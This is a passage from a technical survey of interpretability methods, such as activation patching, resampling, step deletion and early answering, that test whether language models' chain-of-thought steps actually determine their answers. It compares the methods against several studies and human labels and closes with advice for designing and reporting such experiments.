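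The text-editing rate exceeded the patching rate by 20.2 points on two-link chains but by only 6.6 on six-link chains. Because the patching rate stayed at 75–79%, the text-editing rate must have fallen from at least 95% to between 82% and 86%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane infer that text editing is most misleading on easy questions. Part of the pattern may instead come from steps that state the answer, which make up half the steps in a two-link chain but only a sixth in a six-link chain. When one of these steps is edited, the model only has to copy the new name.

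### Longer chains and a weaker model

For Qwen3-1.7B, the patch produced the predicted answer in 54.8% of cases at the best middle layer. The rate fell from 68.4% on two-link chains to 29.7% on six-link chains. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's written reasoning becomes mere narration as questions get harder.

Another explanation is that the weaker model makes more mistakes after the patch. If the patch changes the first name in a six-link chain, the model still has five lookups to do, and an error in any of them will usually produce an answer other than the predicted one. The step then doesn't count as load-bearing, even if the model used the inserted name. Text editing has the same problem. Its rate for this model also fell on longer chains, but stayed 9 to 19 points above the patching rate.

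The researchers discarded more than half of this model's runs, which adds to the uncertainty. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) treats keeping only correct runs as a form of selection. It tests every question, including those the model first answered incorrectly, and includes a placebo edit that changes the wording but not the meaning. A patching study could do both, using a reworded but equivalent prompt as the placebo.

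### Patching into a run that answers directly

Patching can also test what information a trace's activations contain. Suppose an experimenter takes the activations at the 36 in step 2, inserts them into a run that must answer the pencil problem without a trace, and the model answers 31. The activations evidently contained information that helped the second run. But this doesn't show that the original run used the information at that token, because it may have taken its answer from step 3.

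In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) ran this kind of experiment on GSM8K with two general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took the activations at one token of a trace and inserted them at the last token of a prompt that asked for only the answer. They tried every token of the trace at about half of the layers.

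Without a trace, Llama answered 8.7% of the questions correctly and Qwen 19.8%. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of questions in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen, often when the original trace had ended in a wrong answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that individual activations in a trace often contain enough information to solve the problem.

The figures above 99% are high partly because each question had thousands of chances to succeed. At any one layer, the average success rate was only 18–35%. As a control, the researchers took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced the activations with random ones of the same size. The model still answered correctly in 20.7% of these cases, an average of about 135 times per question. Random activations would therefore probably also succeed at least once for many questions.

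Many patches seem to have worked by getting the model to start reasoning again. The model was instructed to give only the answer, but it could still write more after the patch. In Llama, patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when the model then wrote out full working, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just an answer, which is close to its accuracy without any patch. Activations from verbs also succeeded more often (41.8%) than those from numbers going into a calculation (13.2%). If the patches were mainly passing on intermediate results, we would expect numbers to do better.

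Patching worked best at Qwen's last layer, where 35.3% of patches succeeded. No later layer can pass the information on, so a patch there can affect only the next token, which amounts to choosing the first word of the model's reply. That can be enough to start a worked solution, but we learn little from it about what the original trace had computed.

### Directions that lead to the right answer

In a follow-up paper, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the experiment to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles and yes-or-no questions. They inserted activations at late layers and labelled each set "recovering" if it led to the right answer and "failed" otherwise. On average, 17% of the sets were recovering in Llama and 28% in Qwen, and probes could usually distinguish the two kinds.

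For each question, they averaged the recovering activations to get $c^+$ and the failed ones to get $c^-$, and calculated the direction $c^+-0.5\,c^-$. They then rotated the activations at the last token of the direct-answer prompt to point in this direction, keeping their size the same. The table gives average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
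| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, rotated to the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |
| Direct answer, rotated to the question's failed average | 9% | 16% |

The rotated models used an average of 19 tokens per question, compared with about 200 or more for a chain of thought. However, the experimenters needed the right answer to decide which activations were recovering. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", the recovering activations are those that made the model answer "yes", and their average may just push it toward that word. The last row of the table fits this explanation, since guessing would score far above 9% on the many tasks with two options.

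This can't fully explain the gains on arithmetic, where the rotated models wrote out short calculations. But Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict the direction from the prompt alone, and the predicted directions did not improve accuracy. The results show that changing one set of activations can lead the model to the right answer. They don't show that the model already had that answer or that its original trace used those activations.

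### Patching attention heads

A single patch may be too small if a trace's influence is spread over many tokens and heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) therefore takes the outputs of attention heads at every token of a trace and inserts each one into a run without a trace, always at the position just after "The answer is". The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and 32 simple word problems.

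Patching single heads had little effect. The researchers then grouped the trace's tokens by part of speech, chose the three most effective heads for each group, and patched them all together. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence with a maximum of about 0.69, to compare the patched run's next-token probabilities with those of the run with a trace. Patching reduced the divergence from 0.387 to 0.242. It also recovered 18% of the difference between the two runs in how strongly the model favoured the correct answer over the closest alternative. Random activations did not produce a comparable improvement.

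When the activations came from the trace for a different question, the divergence still fell to 0.259, a reduction 88% as large as the original. Dura and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads carry partly reusable support for reasoning. It also means that most of the reduction cannot depend on the question's own intermediate results. The heads may instead carry something more general, such as the kind of answer expected next.

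Switching off the selected heads while the model wrote its trace cut accuracy from 65.6% to 0%, while switching off randomly chosen heads cut it to 37.5%. The selected heads clearly matter to this model, but without them it also stopped following the answer format and confused the question with the worked example in the prompt. As with receiver heads, the test doesn't show which steps the answer depended on. An experimenter could learn more about the steps by changing the heads' outputs at one step's tokens in the original run and checking whether the model gives the answer predicted for that change.

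### Information that may go unused

A probe can find information in a model's activations even if the model never uses it. *SCIT*, which studies models that reason in activations instead of text, therefore uses probes as a supporting check and bases its causal claims mainly on interchange.

Dalton found a case in written addition where probes could detect information in a model's activations, but replacing those activations gave no evidence that the model used it. At the end of the prompt, probes correctly predicted whether a column would receive a carry about 74% of the time in the final version of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. Dalton then replaced the activations of the eight tokens before a column's calculation with those from a matched problem with the opposite carry. If the model used that information, one digit of the answer should have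 changed and the others should have stayed the same. In 64 pairs of problems, the replacement never produced the predicted answer.

A second method learned which part of the activations to exchange, and produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of pairs. Dalton warns that these failures don't show that the model doesn't use the carry, because it could represent the carry across more tokens or layers, or in a form the methods cannot isolate. The patch, at layer 27 of 32, may also have come too late, since patches in Qwen3-4B had stopped working by just over halfway through the model. Dalton chose layer 27 after testing every layer on only 16 problems.

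## Comparing the methods and choosing among them

The table lists what each method measures, what it requires and how it most often goes wrong. A false positive is a high score for a step (or a whole trace) that didn't affect the answer, and a false negative is a low score for one that did.

| Method | What it measures | Access | Cost for n steps | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
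|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Whether the text so far is sufficient for an immediate answer | Text | n short answers | A calculation whose result was already nearly certain | A plan the model hasn't carried out yet |
| Rewriting a step | Total effect of particular content, if the model continues | Text | n edits, with several rollouts each | A reaction to odd or confident wording | A step the model used but can repair |
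| Deletion or attention suppression | Direct effect, and whether a step is necessary given the rest | Text for deletion, open weights for suppression | n forward passes | Disruption from the gap in the text | A result that another line repeats |
| Resampling | Total effect | Text | About 100n rollouts | Sampling noise | A step the model nearly always writes |
| Attention weights | Where heads gather information, which is not a causal effect | Open weights | One forward pass | Recent, repeated or meaningless tokens | Information that arrives by another route |
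| Crossing prompts and traces | Direct effect of the prompt, and indirect effect through the whole trace | Text | Four combinations for each pair of prompts, over many traces | A reaction to the mismatch | A trace the model used but can correct from the prompt |
| Activation patching | Effect of the activations at a step | Open weights | One continuation per step and layer | Activations that also hold other information | A patch that comes too late or covers too little |

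The methods miss different things, so a second test can often catch what the first one missed. For example, resampling misses dependence on a step that the model writes in every rollout, but editing the step can reveal it. Resampling can in turn reveal dependence on a result that a later line repeats, which deletion misses. A second method helps less when it has the same weakness as the first, so a plan that scores low on both early answering and deletion may still have determined the answer.

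### One sentence under four methods

The trace about the base-16 number 66666, from Bogdan and colleagues, shows how far the methods can differ on a single sentence. A base-16 digit normally takes four binary digits, so the model first multiplied the number of digits, 5, by 4 and got 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, only three digits, so the right answer is 19. In sentence 12, the model wrote that it should check by converting the number or looking for a leading zero. In sentence 13, it suggested calculating the number's decimal value. It reached 419,430 in sentence 32 and 19 digits in sentence 41, which conflicted with 20, so it rechecked its work.

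Under resampling, sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in its place. Two led to the right answer, and both proposed converting the number. The other three led to a wrong answer, even though one of them wrote the first digit as 0110, including the leading zero. One of the two successful replacements proposed converting to decimal, as sentence 13 did, so the filter for meaning should exclude it as a near copy.

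Early answering misses the effect of sentence 13 because the forced answer can change to 19 only once most of the conversion is written out, some 20 to 30 sentences later. It then attributes the change to whichever calculation completes the conversion, although the model had been likely to reach 19 since sentence 13.

The receiver heads attended most to sentences that start a calculation or state a key conclusion, and Bogdan and colleagues used these sentences to divide the trace into chunks. One chunk starts at sentence 13. This fits the resampling result but supports it only weakly, because other chunks start with rechecks that just confirmed what the model already had.

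Under attention suppression, the researchers highlight links starting at sentences 12, 32 and 43, but none starting at 13. Hiding sentence 12 affected sentence 43, which states the conflicting result, and sentence 66, which explains it by leading zeros. Hiding sentence 32, which contains 419,430, affected the sentences that later recheck that value. When the text stays fixed, the model can read 419,430 directly in later sentences and doesn't need the suggestion in sentence 13 that led to it. Sentence 13 may still have directly affected the sentences just after it, since the highlighted links are only local peaks.

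Resampling and suppression therefore rank sentences 12 and 13 in opposite orders. Sentence 12 influenced later text but didn't make the right answer more likely, since expected accuracy was still falling at that point. Sentence 13 made the right answer much more likely, mostly through the calculations that followed it.

### Calculations or plans

Across the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied, calculations scored highest under early answering, while plans and expressions of uncertainty scored highest under resampling. Both rankings come from the same traces, so differences in task or model can't explain the disagreement. Both methods also use KL divergence and 100 samples at each point. The main difference is that resampling lets the model continue its reasoning before it answers. A step therefore scores high under early answering if the model can give the answer immediately after it,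 and high under resampling if it makes the model more likely to reach that answer eventually.

The replacement sentences support this explanation. When the model had to replace a calculation, it usually wrote another calculation, often with the same meaning, whereas its replacements for plans varied more. By the time the model starts calculating, its earlier choices have largely determined what it will calculate.

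However, plans and expressions of uncertainty don't always matter most under resampling. In correct responses from Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, Du and colleagues found that calculations were most often consequential on GSM8K, and expressions of uncertainty on two AIME collections. GSM8K's simple word problems may allow so few plans that the model's runs differ mainly in their arithmetic.

### Dependence and difficulty

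Jia and Mu found that models carried more inserted errors forward on harder tasks, and Du and colleagues found consequential steps in more responses on harder problems. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched names in lookup chains and found no such rise on longer chains for Qwen3-4B, and a fall for the weaker Qwen3-1.7B.

"Hard" means different things in these studies. Jia and Mu's harder questions are ones the model often gets wrong, so it is less able to recompute the answer from the prompt. A longer lookup chain has more lookups, but each one is no harder. Dependence also had little room to rise as chains got longer, since text edits already produced the predicted answer at least 95% of the time on Qwen3-4B's shortest chains.

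Lookup errors after the patch could explain part of the fall for the weaker model, which gave a correct, properly formatted answer on only 120 of 250 questions even without a patch. If lookup errors caused all those failures, about one lookup in six went wrong. At that error rate after a patch, the success rate would fall from 68% on two-link chains to about 50% on six-link ones, even if the model relied equally on its steps in both. The observed rate on six-link chains was 30%, so by this rough estimate lookup errors account for about half of the fall. The rest could be a real loss of dependence, or extra errors caused by the patch.

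The measures also respond differently to difficulty. On GSM8K, Du and colleagues found consequential steps mainly in responses with wrong answers, because when the model answered correctly, it had usually been almost certain to succeed. A reliable model could use every name it writes in a lookup chain and still produce no consequential step. To settle this, researchers would need to apply editing, patching and resampling to the same questions, and vary the difficulty of each step separately from the number of steps.

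### Comparing the tests with human labels

*FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven automatic methods with human judgement. Two annotators read 1,183 traces from four language models and looked for signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or an explanation that covers only the chosen option. They labelled 389 traces unfaithful. Editing, deletion and early answering count a trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

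The table shows how closely each of these three tests agrees with the human labels, averaged over the four models. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The biology questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions.

| Test | LogiQA (logic) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | AQuA (algebra) | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
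| Inserted mistakes | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Deleted steps | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Early answering | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

All three tests matched the labels best on algebra, where each line usually feeds into the next. A language model that judged whole traces matched the labels much better than the tests did, with kappas of 0.30 to 0.67 on LogiQA and AQuA.

That doesn't make the judge a better test of dependence. The annotators saw only the text, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that visible signs are a proxy for a reasoning process that nobody can observe directly. The judge's instructions describe much the same signs, so the judge would tend to agree with the annotators whether or not those signs reveal how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning applies here because people who read an explanation judge its plausibility.

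In one published example, the model is asked what "coma" originally stood for. It states in its trace that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and correctly concludes that it didn't stand for anything. Annotators labelled the trace unfaithful because the model overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. That label is debatable, since the conclusion follows from the word's origin. Even if the label is right, it doesn't show whether the model would have answered differently without the line about Greek.

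A model's answer can depend on a trace that skips steps and not on one that is complete. This may be why the annotators labelled more traces unfaithful on hard LogiQA questions (38%) than on easy ones (18%), whereas Jia and Mu's edits suggest that answers depend more on the trace in harder tasks. The labels also partly follow correctness, as the annotators marked 52% of traces with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers.

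Low agreement with these labels is therefore only weak evidence against a dependence test. But it doesn't show that the tests are right either, because the tests recorded only whether the answer changed. A better check would use cases where the experimenter already knows what the answer depends on.

### Whether a reader can spot the important steps

Du and colleagues used language models as judges, asking them to estimate how much a given step changed the chance of the final answer. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer, the full response and the step. The researchers compared the estimates with advantages measured from rollouts, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a ranking puts the consequential steps at the top. About 2% of steps were consequential, so a random ranking would score about 0.02. The researchers estimate that sampling noise would limit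 even a perfect judge to about 0.6.

The best judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 0.065 on the main test set and 0.080 on a separate competition. Models trained on measured advantages did better, but mostly on responses with wrong answers, where they scored 0.28–0.30 on the main test set, compared with 0.065–0.10 on correct responses. Wrong responses may be easier because the consequential step is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise. A trained 1.7-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 27-billion-parameter one, so a more capable reader didn't help much. The task is hard partly because advantage depends on what else the model might have written, which a reader can't see.

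Nikankin and colleagues tested the easier task of telling important steps from removable ones in a balanced sample, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right at most 60% of the time, even when it was given the whole trace. Probes that read the model's activations at the step were right about 80% of the time or more. On the HARP problems, their accuracy fell by 10 to 25 percentage points when the activations came from the step without the text before it.

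The labels for this test came from the gradient search, so the probes might have learned to predict the gradients instead of the effect of removing a step. The researchers therefore trained new probes on labels from the random-order search, and these were right 75–83% of the time. This result removes much of the concern about circularity, though both searches used the same tests of whether a step could be removed.

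The comparison with Gemini is less fair because the probes learned from many labelled steps, while Gemini had no examples. Gemini was also instructed to judge whether later sentences would keep their logical support, but the labels depend on whether the model could still reach the right answer.

In another experiment, one model read a different model's trace, and a probe on the reader's activations predicted the writer's important steps about as well as a probe on the writer's own activations. The reader received only the text, so the text must contain much of the information, at least for a system trained to find it. The gap between 60% and 80% therefore reflects the difference between prompting and training more than the difference between text and activations.

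An accuracy of 80% would also be less useful where important steps are rare. If 2% of steps are important and a probe classifies 80% of each kind correctly, only about 8% of the steps it flags will be important. Judges and probes can suggest which steps to test, but those steps still need to be tested.

### Choosing a procedure

Whatever the budget, the experimenter should first decide which question to answer. Resampling is the method for testing whether the answer would have been different without a given step, and an edit or a patch is the way to test whether the model uses a particular number. The experimenter should then measure how often the model gives the same answer without a chain of thought, because a low score for a step means something different if the model didn't need the chain of thought at all.

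A user with text access only must still be able to make the model continue from a partial trace. If a service doesn't allow that, the user can observe the trace but can't run these tests on its steps. Otherwise, a reasonable order is:

1. Force an answer after each step, to find out when the answer becomes available.
2. Sample 100 rollouts from each of about ten evenly spaced points, to find out when it becomes likely.
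3. Where the share of rollouts reaching the answer changes between two points, sample from the steps between them.
4. Edit a specific value in the steps that stand out, and count how often the answer changes to the predicted one.

For a trace of 144 sentences, the second stage takes about 1,000 rollouts instead of more than 14,000. With 100 rollouts at each point, it can reliably detect a difference of about 0.2. It will miss a helpful step and a harmful one if they fall between the same two points and their effects cancel out.

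With open weights, the experimenter can start by deleting or suppressing each step and recording the log probability of the answer and of the later steps. Steps that repeat a result should also be deleted or suppressed in groups, and attention weights can suggest which distant steps to pair. The experimenter should also resample from plans and expressions of doubt, even if they score low on these tests. Patching can then test a specific value, preferably across several layers, starting from the earliest.

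A user with plenty of computation available can sample 50 rollouts after every step and pool neighbouring steps with Du and colleagues' changepoint method. Any further computation is better used on more questions, with several traces for each, than on more rollouts from one trace. Running deletion and early answering on the same steps is also worthwhile, because it shows how well these tests, which need less computation, predict total effects for that model.

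Some controls apply to most of these tests:

- Reword the step without changing its meaning. If the answer changes as often as it does after the edit, the edited content may not be the cause.
- Apply the same intervention to random steps of similar length and position.
- Include a change that ought to alter the answer, such as a new number in the prompt before the model writes a fresh trace. If a patch of that number often fails, low scores from patching mean little.
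- Test the selected steps again with new samples, because the highest scores in the first round are usually too high.

When publishing a result, researchers should report how they chose the questions and how many they dropped, how they divided the traces, which answer they tracked, and whether the later steps could change. They should also give the number of steps tested, the number of rollouts and the uncertainty in each estimate.

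Reporting each test's result separately is more useful than giving a single importance score. For step 2 of the pencil problem, an invented report might read: "Changing 36 to 46 and letting the model continue gave 41 in 88 of 100 rollouts, compared with none after a rewording. Deleting the step while keeping steps 3 and 4 left the answer at 31 in 99 of 100." A reader could tell that the model uses the 36 when it continues from step 2 but no longer needs it once steps 3 and 4 are written.
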